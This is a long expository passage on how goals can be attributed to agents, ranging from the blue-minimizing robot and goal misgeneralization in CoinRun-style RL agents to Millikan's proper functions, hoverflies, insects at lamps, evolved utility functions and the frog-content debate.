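Not everyone accepts that a designer's goal also belongs to what the designer built. Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) imagines a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward, sweeps the camera around, and measures the colour of the image. If the blue in part of the image exceeds a threshold, it fires the laser at the corresponding part of the world and then continues. Anyone watching would say it wants to get rid of blue objects. It might be a surgical robot for destroying cancer cells that doctors have dyed blue, or a government weapon against terrorists in blue uniforms.

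Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector produces a hologram of something blue. Destroying the projector would get rid of the blue, but the robot fires at the hologram instead, with no effect, every time it enters the room. Next he puts a lens over the camera that inverts the colours, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot starts shooting yellow things, and doesn't resist the lens or correct for it.

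He adds that giving the robot human-level intelligence in a separate module, with no control over the program, would not change this. The module could understand holograms perfectly and would still watch the robot fire at one.

| Possible goal | Where the designers expected it to work | With the hologram | With the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less blue in the world | achieves it | fails | fails |
| Less blue in the camera image | achieves it | fails | achieves it |
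| Firing at whatever registers as blue | achieves it | achieves it | achieves it |

The only goal in the table that the robot achieves everywhere is almost a copy of its program. One could write a more complicated goal with exceptions for holograms and lenses, but Alexander compares this to overfitting, where a curve is adjusted to pass through every data point until it explains nothing. He concludes that the robot executes behaviour and doesn't maximise anything. The designers had a goal, but turning it into code did not give the robot that goal.

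The robot may still have been a good choice for reducing blue, even though it fails in front of a hologram. An alternative robot might inspect every blue thing for a projector before firing. This robot copes with holograms, but the inspections slow it down, so it destroys only 95% of the blue objects the original would. If holograms occur in 2% of rooms, the original has a value of 0.98 and the cautious one 0.95. If they occur in 10% of rooms, the figures are 0.90 and 0.95. A designer who wants less blue should therefore build the original whenever fewer than 5% of rooms contain holograms. Alexander's terrorists had no hologram projectors, so his robot may have been an excellent design.

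Richard Kennaway made a related point in the comments on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*. He said that denying the robot a goal because it runs a program is like denying it one because it is made of atoms. In the environment it was built for, it destroys blue objects, and in control theory terms it is a system that keeps their number at zero. If it met blue objects that lasers couldn't damage, it would be a control system facing a disturbance too strong for it. He compared it to a thermostat, which keeps a room at a constant temperature when left in place but looks like a mere switch if someone takes it off the wall and warms its sensor by hand.

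Alexander answered that a real goal has to persist regardless of context. A robot that really had the goal of killing terrorists would try to stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, since reprogramming would leave more terrorists alive. The blue-minimising robot would let the hacker do it. Alexander later accepted that the robot has goals in a broader sense, and restated his thesis as the claim that such goals are not "context-independent and reflective". By then he and Kennaway hardly disagreed about the robot, but Alexander wanted a kind of goal that doesn't need a reference environment like the one Kennaway had specified.

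The robot would fail Alexander's hacker test whatever its goals were, because it has no information about hackers or about its own program. But he is right that Kennaway's answer depends on the designers. One commenter joked that blue aliens who thrived on laser light would take the robot for an automatic baby feeder. If such aliens had built an identical robot, its purpose would be to feed blue things, and it would fail whenever its laser killed one. Two identical robots in the same room would then have opposite goals, which the argument from duplicates was meant to rule out. Animals are a further difficulty because they have no maker, unless natural selection can stand in for one.

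Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *An algorithm with preferences*, returned to the robot and separated what an entity is, what it does and what it wants. What it is is its algorithm, and what it does is its output in the environment. What it wants is an interpretation of these. Researchers often hide the interpretation by writing the algorithm with a variable for the goal already in it, as alH(u), where H is the entity and u is its utility function. A program that arrives without such a variable has to be divided into a general procedure and a goal, and this may be possible in several ways:

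alH = alHᵢ(uᵢ)

Each value of i gives a different division of the same algorithm. The blue-minimising robot could be a general procedure for destroying things of a given colour, with the colour set to blue, or a procedure for firing at pixels above some threshold, with the threshold as its only setting. Armstrong notes that knowing the general form helps us to deduce what the entity wants, while knowing only the finished algorithm does not. The maker's records therefore have some value as evidence. If the factory also made red- and green-minimising robots from the same plans, changing only the colour setting, that would be a good reason to prefer the first division.

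### CoinRun and the limits of a training environment

The robot's designers wrote its program themselves. If they had instead trained it by rewarding it whenever it destroyed something blue, they would have had to provide an environment, but the intended environment could still be hard to identify. The CoinRun experiments show how this can happen.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to test how trained agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The only reward is for collecting the coin, so Langosco and colleagues rewarded exactly what the designers wanted when they trained their agent. But when they moved the coin, the agent's fixed policy generally ran past it.

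The follow-up paper *CoinRun* (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels and then moved the coin. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the new levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Even a player that cannot see the coin will sometimes run into it, and *CoinRun* suggests that the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A second agent, which kept learning in the new levels but never received reward there, went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

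Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why the original training could not separate a true goal, such as getting the coin, from a proxy goal, such as reaching the right-hand end. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true one. All of the original training levels were non-distinguishing.

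Adding a few distinguishing levels may not help. Suppose that a proportion α of the training levels distinguish the goals, and that the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy goal optimally loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so it loses at most α on average. Real training is imperfect and may stop at any policy whose average reward is within some margin ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no greater than ε, training may stop at the policy that pursues the proxy.

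They tested this in three grid games. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese somewhere else. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish, and separating the two in 1% of the training levels was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. More limited variety can also work. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the trained agent could then find it anywhere in a level.

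Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the policy's score and the best possible score on that level. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is far from the corner, so training concentrates on those levels. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods they tried taught the mouse to pursue the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing. One of these methods did worse than ordinary training in a harder game with keys and chests, because it had to estimate the best possible score from experience and did so badly.

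These results show that "the environment its maker intended" is ambiguous. The makers of the CoinRun network built levels with the coin on the right, but they hoped for a network that would get the coin anywhere. "Get the coin" and "go right" explain the network's behaviour equally well in the levels they built, so only a prior can decide between them there, but "go right" explains it much better in the wider range of levels they had in mind. The intended environment therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent has the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues call what the designers reward the "intended objective" and what the policy appears to pursue in the new levels the "behavioural objective".

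Looking inside the system doesn't settle the matter either. The training method used a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and so guides the policy's learning. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. They peaked just before the end wall, yet the policy kept moving right, through the wall, when it could. The critic's estimates therefore matched neither the designers' goal of reaching the coin nor the policy's behavior.

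The keys and chests game, which Langosco and colleagues also studied, has a different kind of proxy. The player gets a reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the trained network still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Judged in its training environment, the network collected keys in order to open chests, but in the new environment it looks as if it valued keys for themselves.

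More recent work gives some support to judging agents by what they do outside training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some learned a single target and others learned one target and then a second. Each agent then faced 276 new combinations of two objects, with 100 trials of each, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first. They gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

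P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

A difference of 1, for example, means that the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. When Brown and Young held back a quarter of the pairs and fitted the scores to the rest, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the missing pairs. Nothing in the training had required these choices to be consistent. Features of the first target kept some of their value after the second stage of training, so the choices were not simply preferences for the latest target. When two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas the maze network of Langosco and colleagues had followed colour, so it is hard to predict which feature an agent will pick up.

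One set of scores for each agent worked well across hundreds of new environments, which weakens the objection that goals judged in the present environment change whenever the agent moves to a new one. But Brown and Young changed only what the agents saw, not how the mazes worked. If a hidden trapdoor in front of every red cross had dropped the agent next to a blue ring, an agent that had stopped learning would have kept heading for the cross and reached the ring every time. Judged by where it ended up, it would have wanted rings.

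## The view that the environment of evolution counts

Natural selection preserved an animal's inherited behaviour because of its effects in certain environments. On this view, those are the environments in which to judge the behaviour, since an animal has no maker whose intentions we could consult instead.

To apply this view, we first identify the trait, here an inherited rule for turning inputs into actions. We then find the effect that made selection favour the rule, ignoring side effects. Finally, we work out the conditions in which the rule had this effect, and attribute to the animal the goal that the rule serves in those conditions.

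Suppose the ancestors of the light-seeking creature lived in moonlit fields, where predators hunted under the bushes. Those that moved towards light reached the open and left more offspring. The creature's goal is then to reach open sky, and it makes a mistake when it burns itself on the lamp. The choice of environment alone doesn't establish this, because moving towards light in the field also led to open sky. The argument also relies on the history of selection, which favours open sky because being near light helped the ancestors only when it got them away from the bushes.

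### Functions that come from history

A trait's selected-effect function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed one of the best-known theories of such functions, which she calls proper functions. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) says, roughly, that an item has the function F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F and exists partly because they did F. Earlier hearts pumped blood, and there are hearts today because they did, so the function of a heart is to pump blood. Earlier hearts also made a thumping noise, but that isn't why there are hearts today.

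By Millikan's definition, a diseased heart that can't pump blood still has the function of pumping it, because a thing's function depends on what its predecessors did. Millikan contrasts her account with that of Robert Cummins, for whom a thing's function is what it contributes to some larger system. By Cummins's standard, clouds have the function of making rain, but Millikan objects that clouds have no purpose.

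Her definition has a second part, for things produced by something that already has a function. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* gives the example of a screwdriver that somebody picks up to drive a particular screw. The screwdriver inherits the function of driving that screw from the person's intention. The two-bitser and the blue-minimising robot could get their functions from their makers or users in the same way. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that every selected-effects theory needs inherited functions of this kind, partly to deal with traits that first appear during an animal's lifetime.

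Millikan uses the term "Normal" conditions for those in which a trait historically performed its function. She capitalizes the N because these conditions need not be common. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of lecture notes, explains that she doesn't rely on what is statistically normal because many different conditions are normal in that sense. For instance, a red face can come from sunburn, exertion, heat or embarrassment.

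Hoverflies show how rare Normal conditions can be. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, takes the example from the biologists Collett and Land. A male hovers in one place and darts after passing females. He turns away from a female and accelerates in a straight line, so as to meet her further along her path. If her image is *a* degrees from the centre of his view and moving at *v* degrees per second, the turn he makes, in degrees, is

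turn = a − v/10 ± 180

For example, if a spot is 30 degrees to the right and moving further right at 200 degrees per second, he turns 30 − 20 − 180 = −170 degrees, or 170 degrees to the left.

Dividing by 10 works because females are all about the same size, so the male first sees them from about 0.7 metres away, and because they all fly at about 8 metres per second. If females were larger or faster, the rule would generally send him to the wrong place. The number 10 therefore reflects the environment in which the rule evolved.

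Males follow the same rule when the target is a dried pea or a flying block of wood. In the wild they chase pebbles, distant birds and tiny midges, and only rarely a female. Millikan still takes the rule's purpose to be bringing males and females together, because the rule spread partly by doing so. If we went by what usually happens, we would instead say that a male wants to chase small moving things. The darting may also attract predators, but that isn't its purpose, because it didn't help the rule to spread. Millikan calls the purpose "unexpressed" because it doesn't depend on the fly representing it internally. Her theory can therefore apply to agents that neither learn nor represent goals.

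### A composite of past conditions

The past conditions that shaped a trait are often called its "environment of evolutionary adaptedness". *Sense and Nonsense* (Laland, 2002) traces the phrase to work that the psychiatrist John Bowlby published in 1969. For humans, people generally took it to mean the world of Stone Age hunter-gatherers in the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago.

In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) define the environment of evolution as a statistical composite of the past conditions that affected how well a trait worked, weighted by how often each condition occurred and how much it mattered for fitness (roughly, how well a design spreads its own genes). They reject the idea that it is a place, a habitat or a period. Its description can be as simple as "the temperature was always above freezing", or it can be very detailed. One of their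 detailed examples is that shrikes might be 17.6% more likely to prey on kangaroo rats under a cloudless full moon than under a new moon, at a certain time of year and for rats that move about in a certain way.

Each trait has its own composite, so the one for the human eye differs from the one for language. Tooby and Cosmides still use "Pleistocene" as shorthand for the human case, with a few exceptions such as the ability of adults in herding peoples to digest milk. A composite can include as much variation as the ancestors met, so Tooby and Cosmides reject the complaint that the idea makes the past look uniform.

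The environment of evolution resembles the set of environments that Russell and Subramanian's designer has in mind, except that it uses historical frequencies instead of the designer's expectations. It also weights environments by their effect on fitness. Suppose the light-seeking creature's ancestors spent 95% of nights in open fields, where moving towards light raised their expected number of offspring by 0.02 a night, and 5% near brush fires, where it lowered that number by 0.3. The average gain is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 and the average loss is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, so light-seeking spreads, although the few nights near fires count for almost as much as all the others. If fires occurred on 7% of nights, the loss would be 0.021 and the gain only 0.0186, and light-seeking would die out.

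We can't calculate these weights without measuring each condition by its effect on fitness, so the evolutionary composite already includes a standard of success. By contrast, a designer's probabilities measure only how likely each environment is, so someone with another goal could use the same ones.

### The case for history

This view is attractive mainly because it relies on facts that don't depend on the observer. The ancestors of hoverflies left descendants by meeting females, not by chasing pebbles, whatever use we have for a description of hoverflies. Dennett, by contrast, thought that the best description of a two-bitser's state was a practical question. The facts about ancestors can be hard to discover, but Tooby and Cosmides reply that this doesn't justify using present conditions instead, and that living organisms carry a good deal of evidence about the past, as the hoverfly's turning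 rule does.

History also explains why the policy exists. Meeting a female tomorrow doesn't explain why a male has his turning rule today. Symons (1990) stresses in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that to call a trait an adaptation is to claim that its advantage over the alternatives helped to produce it. How many offspring an individual happens to have is a different matter. Tooby and Cosmides even call present selection pressures causally irrelevant to the present design of organisms.

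The view also leaves plenty of room for an agent to make mistakes. One of Tooby and Cosmides's examples comes from the Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements where unrelated children grew up together in small groups. As adults, they had little sexual interest in one another. The proposed explanation is an inherited mechanism that dampens sexual interest in anyone with whom a person spent the first few years of life. Among our ancestors, such people were usually close relatives, so the mechanism reduced inbreeding. It needs a memory of early childhood, but the rule that uses this memory stays the same. On the evolutionary view, the mechanism is for avoiding sex with relatives, and in the kibbutz it wrongly classified unrelated people as relatives.

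Someone who judged the behaviour by its present results would have to look for a benefit in the kibbutz itself. Tooby and Cosmides parody this approach by suggesting that strangers might be easier to deceive than childhood companions and so make better mates. They complain that one can always invent such an explanation. The same problem arises when someone explains a broken thermostat's behaviour by giving it the goal of a freezing house.

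The drawback of this view is that two identical animals with different pasts can have different goals, and one that came together by accident would have none. Millikan accepts this. She compares present behaviour to litmus paper, which shows that a liquid is acidic by turning red but doesn't make it acidic. She argues that an animal's behaviour is an excellent sign that it has a purpose, because nothing as complex as an animal has ever arisen in our world without the right sort of history.

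### Animals in the wrong surroundings

Sea turtles usually hatch at night and crawl towards the brighter, lower horizon, which on a natural beach is over the sea. Lights behind the beach can lead them inland, towards roads and buildings. In the early 1980s, entomologists in Western Australia found male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, whose shiny brown glass and small bumps resemble a female's wing cases.

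On the evolutionary view, the hatchlings wanted the sea and the beetles wanted a female, because reaching those allowed their ancestors to reproduce. If only present results counted, we would have to say that the hatchlings wanted to reach the road and the beetles wanted the bottles. "The brighter horizon" and "a shiny brown surface" also describe what the animals pursue, in both the old surroundings and the new. Philosophers dispute whether evolutionary history rules out these more immediate goals, usually using the example of a frog that snaps at flies.

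There is much better evidence about how insects behave at lamps. The footnote in *Information, evolution and utility* credited moths with a utility for flying towards light. Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024), in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, filmed insects in three dimensions and found that at close range they turn their backs to the light and don't generally fly towards it.

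In the field, Fabian and colleagues recorded 477 videos of insects from ten orders, which are broad groups such as beetles and flies. They saw three unusual manoeuvres near lamps. Insects circled the lamp, climbed steeply away from it until they lost speed, or flipped upside down above it and often crashed.

| Lighting | Videos | Share showing at least one of these manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 41 | 7% |
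| Ultraviolet bulb facing down | 125 | 98% |
| Ultraviolet bulb facing up | 83 | 83% |
| Ultraviolet tube | 127 | 94% |
| Lit white sheet on the ground | 46 | 91% |
| Lit white sheet overhead | 55 | 15% |

In the laboratory, Fabian and colleagues attached small markers to dragonflies and moths to track their body angle. The insects mostly flew at right angles to the direction of the lamp. Yellow underwing moths typically tilted sideways by about 14 degrees under a diffuse ceiling light, but by 48 degrees near a lamp.

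Fabian and colleagues attribute this to a reflex that keeps an insect's back towards the brightest part of its view. For as long as insects have flown, that has usually been the sky, so the reflex keeps them the right way up. Beside a lamp, the reflex tilts them sideways, which makes them turn and circle the lamp. In 300 simulated flights with this reflex, the typical insect got neither nearer to the lamp nor further away. In simulations without it, the typical insect moved away at 1.85 metres per second.

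An older theory is that insects steer by the moon and mistake lamps for it. Their goal would then be to keep a straight course, and they should keep the light on the same side of their bodies. Fabian and colleagues tested this by switching between two lamps while insects were circling. Of the 37 insects that went on to circle the second lamp, 25 changed direction, which counts against the theory.

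These experiments show that if we misidentify an agent's policy, we also misidentify its goal, even if we know the selective environment perfectly. If moths had a rule for flying towards light, we would look for a benefit that their ancestors got from reaching it, such as meeting other moths. Since their rule is to keep their backs to the light, the more likely goal is staying upright.

The sheets also illustrate Tooby and Cosmides's point that the environment of evolution isn't a place. Most insects under the overhead sheet flew normally, even though they were still close to an artificial lamp. The sheet reproduced only one feature of their ancestors' surroundings, a broad source of light from above.

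The explanation doesn't cover every insect. Oleander hawkmoths and vinegar flies flew over ultraviolet lamps without much trouble, and Fabian and colleagues don't know why. They also didn't test whether lamps attract insects from far away. They cite an experiment in which only 2 of 50 moths released 85 metres from a light ended their flight at it, so lamps may mostly trap insects that happen to pass nearby. Because they studied flight rather than evolutionary history, the claim that selection favoured the reflex because it keeps insects upright is still an inference, though a good one.

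### Which utility function selection would produce

Biologists usually start with an animal's behaviour and look for its function. Some economists start instead with a set of environments and ask which utility function would spread in them. In *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, Robson and Robalino (2025) compare evolution to the owner of a firm and the individual to a manager. The owner can't watch everything the manager does, so the owner designs a contract that rewards the right results. Similarly, an individual can inherit a utility function that reflects how valuable food was to many generations of its ancestors, and then decide for itself how to get food.

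In their model, an individual divides its time among several foods, each of which it can look for in several places. The share of time it spends on food *i* is πᵢ, and pᵢ is its chance of finding that food at the place it chooses. It produces offspring at the rate

λ(π₁p₁, π₂p₂, ...)

where λ increases with the supply of each food. If the chances have stayed the same for long enough, selection can fix the best places and the best shares of time directly. If they change too quickly for that, it is better for the individual to have λ as its own utility function and to use what it knows about local conditions.

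For example, suppose there are two foods, roots and berries, and λ is the square root of π₁p₁ × π₂p₂. Spending half the time on each is then always best. The chance of finding roots is 0.5 everywhere. The chance of finding berries is 0.8 on the hill and 0.2 by the river in half of all generations, and the reverse in the other half. An individual that goes to the better place has offspring at a rate of 0.316. One that always goes to the hill has the same rate when the hill is better but only 0.158 when it is worse, for an average of 0.237. Using local knowledge therefore raises the average rate by a third.

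This reason for individuals to have utility functions doesn't apply to all agents that don't learn. Where conditions are stable, selection can produce what Robson and Robalino call an automaton, which responds well without having λ inside it. The male hoverfly's turning rule seems to work this way. For such an animal, λ describes what selection favoured, and the model gives no reason to think the animal has a utility function of its own.

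Robson and Robalino also ask why individuals don't simply value offspring. They answer that nobody has enough offspring to learn from. Suppose option A leads to two offspring with probability 2/3 and otherwise to one, while option B leads to two with probability 1/3 and otherwise to one. An individual that tries each option once, then commits to whichever did better and tosses a coin if they tie, chooses A only two times in three. Its final choice yields 14/9 offspring on average, compared with 5/3 for an individual born preferring A. If the two types start equally common, and we count only the offspring that follow the final choice, the type born preferring A will be about twice as common as the other after ten generations.

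The model in *Information, evolution and utility* shows why we might value actions as well as results. An individual decides whether to eat something. If it eats, it survives to reproduce with probability *p*, and if it doesn't, with probability *q*. It gets an imperfect signal of each probability, s_p and s_q, and turns them into estimates with a single fixed rule, φ. Success is worth 1, failure 0, and the act of eating is worth *y*. The individual eats if

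y + φ(s_p) > φ(s_q)

If the individual's estimates are perfect, selection favours a *y* of zero, so that it cares only about success. Otherwise, the best *y* is almost never zero. Suppose that when the individual thinks eating lowers its chance of success by 0.1, eating actually makes no difference on average. The best *y* is then 0.1, because it corrects the error exactly where the decision is close. This model suggests that an evolved utility function would often include rewards for actions, which MacDermott and colleagues excluded.

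What an individual values may even depend on the other options in front of it. Suppose our ancestors could judge the dangers of a hunt fairly well, but could not tell when the next famine would come. A strong desire for meat would make them hunt when it was too dangerous, and a weak one would make them pass up meat that was within reach. They would do better if they enjoyed meat moderately and also suffered from seeing it uneaten. Someone who inherited these desires might willingly stay out of a restaurant but find it hard to refuse a steak once inside.

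All this depends on the assumption that the individual uses the same rule, φ, for every signal. Someone who got no pleasure from eating, but always overestimated its benefits by 0.1, would make the same choices as someone with a *y* of 0.1. The single rule excludes this possibility, because an equal error in both estimates would cancel out. Without that restriction, we couldn't tell from behaviour whether selection had produced a taste or a false belief. The paper defends the restriction by arguing that it is much easier to evolve a liking for carrots than a knowledge of vitamins, which seems plausible. The model also derives only which utility function would evolve, having assumed from the start that the individual maximises some expected utility.

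The models also assume that the most successful type takes over. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) argues that evolution in general has no objective to maximise. Organisms only have to survive long enough to reproduce, and many designs can do that. By Symons's definition, an adaptation needs only to have done better than its alternatives. So an evolved policy may not be the best one for any natural goal, even in its own selective environment. We should judge it against the alternatives that were available, as Russell and Subramanian judge programs.

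### Executing adaptations

In Oesterheld's formula, a system's goal is whatever a hypothetical chooser wanted when it picked the system. If natural selection were literally the chooser, hoverflies, turtles and oak trees would all have the goal of spreading their genes, because selection favours every design for doing that. We then couldn't use the formula to tell how their goals differ.

Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, reject this. They argue, in a now well-known phrase, that organisms are "adaptation-executers" and not "fitness-maximizers". Selection built the mechanisms that produce behaviour, and those mechanisms now run whether or not they still help. To explain why a woman salts her eggs, Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism gives people a taste for salt, and how that taste fitted the need for salt and the chances of finding it in the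 Pleistocene, rather than how salting her eggs increases her fitness. Some of these mechanisms pursue goals such as staying warm or protecting a baby, but Tooby and Cosmides think it is probably impossible to build any system whose goal is to maximise its fitness.

One could object that the slogan confuses how an animal acts with why. A chess computer only executes instructions, but it also picks the moves it rates most likely to win. The comparison is fair for animals that weigh possible results, but it doesn't seem to fit the hoverfly. The chess computer scores each position and would choose a different move if the scores changed. As far as anyone knows, nothing in the hoverfly scores meetings with females. Those meetings help explain why he has his turning rule, but not how the rule works.

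The slogan is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that animals want to maximise their fitness than to the claim that hatchlings want to reach the sea. But the second claim still needs an argument that gets from what a trait is for to what the animal wants. A heart has a selected-effect function, and nobody thinks it wants to pump blood. We could restrict the view to traits that control behaviour, but Millikan herself puts the hoverfly's purpose in the same class as the eyeblink reflex's. If a blink comes too late to keep out a speck of dust, the reflex has failed to do what it evolved to do, but we wouldn't ordinarily say the reflex wanted anything.

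## Whether evolution picks out one environment and one goal

Even if an animal wants whatever its behaviour was selected for, the evolutionary view works only if evolutionary history determines one reference environment for each policy and one goal within that environment. Critics doubt that it can determine either.

### Which part of the past counts

To use Tooby and Cosmides's composite of past conditions, we need to know which period it covers, because traits often spread for one reason and persist for another. Some biologists think feathers first spread because they kept animals warm and only later helped with flight, although others think flight came first. The organs some eels use to stun prey may have begun as organs for sensing it. If the environment in which those organs first spread fixed the eel's goal, then an eel stunning a fish would have only the goal of finding it.

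Schwartz (1999) explains in *Proper Function and Recent Selection* that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith used examples like the eel to argue for a "modern history" account of functions. On this account, a trait's function is the effect for which selection has recently favoured it, usually by removing individuals with a worse version. The account also covers traits that have lost their use, and *Sex and Death* (Sterelny and Griffiths 1999) gives the example of the human appendix, which housed bacteria that broke down cellulose for our distant ancestors. We no longer need to digest cellulose, so on this account housing those bacteria is no longer the appendix's function.

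Dennett left open how long a track record the two-bitser needs, but the philosopher Paul Griffiths has an answer for living things. A "recent" period is one long enough that a useless trait would have begun to decay, as eyes do in animals that live in caves. Its length depends on the mutation rate and the population size, not on an observer's choice. In a simplified example, one gene copy in 100,000 mutates harmfully in each generation, and noticeable decay needs 100 such mutations. A population of 10,000 animals with two copies each has one harmful mutation every five generations, so the period is 500 generations. In a population of a million, it is five generations.

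On this view, animals can lose a goal without changing their behaviour. Suppose some light-seeking creatures drifted to an island without predators and lived there for thousands of generations. Reaching open sky would no longer be their goal, even if they still moved towards light.

Schwartz objects that selection may not have acted recently even on obviously useful traits. Selection needs inherited variation, and there may be little of it in the traits that matter most. Stearns and Kawecki inserted pieces of DNA into fruit flies at random and found that the more a trait mattered for fitness, the less it varied. When a harmful variant appears, it may die out for an unrelated reason. For example, chicks with feathers that are bad for flying might die of cold before they try to fly. Similarly, when geneticists bred mice without a gene called Syk to study its role in the immune system, most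 of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because the gene also helps blood vessels develop.

Godfrey-Smith accepts that if many traits persist in this way, many claims about functions are false. Griffiths is more lenient, because he also counts selection that would have acted if the mutation rate had not fallen below the expected rate. Schwartz instead proposes that a trait has a function if selection favoured it for some effect at any time in the past, and if that effect has recently helped its bearers to survive and reproduce.

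| Trait and effect | Any past selection is enough | Godfrey-Smith | Schwartz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers for flight, with recent selection for flying well | function | function | function |
| Feathers for flight, with no recent variation | function | no function | function |
| The appendix for digesting cellulose | function | no function | no function |

Schwartz's definition seems the best of these for attributing goals. Under it, humans don't have the goal of digesting cellulose, and birds don't lose the goal of flying just because no badly feathered birds have hatched lately. It also requires us to judge a trait in two environments, one where selection favoured it and one where it has recently been useful.

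A trait's history can be very hard to discover. Amundson and Lauder (1994) think it is virtually impossible to identify past selection on any particular structure. If they are right, we often won't know what an animal's goal is, but it could still have one.

Ancestors also lived in different places at the same time. *Functions and Populations* (2024) responds to critics who think the choice of population in theories of function is arbitrary. It defines a population as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. If light-seeking creatures lived in two valleys, and those in one never met or competed with those in the other, they would form two populations, each with its own composite of past conditions.

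The variety of past environments is manageable because a reference environment can be a weighted set of them. It is harder to choose between the environments in which a trait first spread and those that have recently maintained it, because the choice depends on whether we want to explain why the trait spread or why it is still here. For the hoverfly's turning rule, the two explanations probably give the same goal.

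### What the frog is after

A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Such things are often flies, which feed the frog, but Bergman notes that a stray pellet from a BB gun might set off the same response. The frog's goal could be to catch flies, food, or small dark moving things.

Philosophers usually ask what the frog's internal signal represents. Teleosemantic theories answer such questions by appeal to biological functions. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, a theory has the "indeterminacy problem" if it supports several answers where science and common sense support only one.

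Jerry Fodor argued that all such theories have this problem. Suppose that, in the ponds where frogs evolved, flies were the only small dark moving things. Snapping at flies was then as useful as snapping at small dark moving things, so selection could not have favoured one over the other. Under Oesterheld's formula, too, a chooser who expected such a pond would pick the snapping frog equally readily for either goal, so the frog's behaviour wouldn't change the relative odds of the two goals. The same difficulty arises for the network trained on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end.

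The most common reply relies on the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction, according to *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*. Selection favours a trait for one of its properties only if that property helped to cause the trait's success. The flies' nutrients kept frogs alive, but the flies' dark colour didn't feed them, so the colour seems to be a side effect, like the heart's thumping.

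Sober's distinction rules out side effects, but it doesn't settle whether a trait was selected for a means or for the end it served. A frog that ignored small dark moving things would have starved even in a pond full of flies. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, frogs got fed by detecting such things, so both the detecting and the feeding helped to cause the trait's success.

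Millikan bases the signal's meaning on what the frog uses it for, which is catching prey. The prey-catching system helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped, so the signal means that frog food is there. Snapping at a pellet is therefore a mistake, however common pellets become.

One objection is that this reasoning makes the signal's meaning far too specific. Snapping did the ancestors no good if the fly carried a disease or a crow was nearby, so perhaps the signal means "healthy food and no crow". Millikan can exclude gravity and oxygen, which the ancestors also needed, because she counts only conditions that vary with the signal, but it is less clear that this excludes the disease. *How Frogs See the World* argues instead that the content should fit the best scientific explanation of the frog's behaviour, and that Millikan's account wrongly leaves out being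 small, dark and moving.

The philosopher Karen Neander considers how the signal arises. A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value. Selection could not have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. The signal therefore means that something small, dark and moving is there, so snapping at a pellet is not a mistake. Frogs can still make mistakes. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

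Neander also has to explain why the signal isn't about the light that reaches the frog's eye, since the visual system responds to that too. She answers that responding to the light was a means of responding to the speck, and not the other way round. Without restriction, this rule would make the signal about the food instead of the speck, because responding to specks was a means of getting fed. Neander applies it only to things that the visual system can respond to, which excludes nutritional value.

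Paul Pietroski's invented creatures, the kimu, are a test case for these theories much like the light-seeking creature. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation made some of them detect and enjoy red. Those kimu climb the nearest hill every morning to see something red, such as the sunrise. The mutation spread only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the signal that sends them uphill means that there are fewer snorf that way. On Neander's, it means that there is something red. Pietroski points out that if we planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. A kimu might never have seen a snorf and might not be able to recognise one.

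Millikan's theory implies that such an animal wants to avoid snorf, which is hard to believe. She accepts this, and asks how else a tortoise, which can't see nutritional value, could think that there is food somewhere. The philosopher Carolyn Price defends her on the grounds that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing the sunrise, but people often climb hills to see the sunrise.

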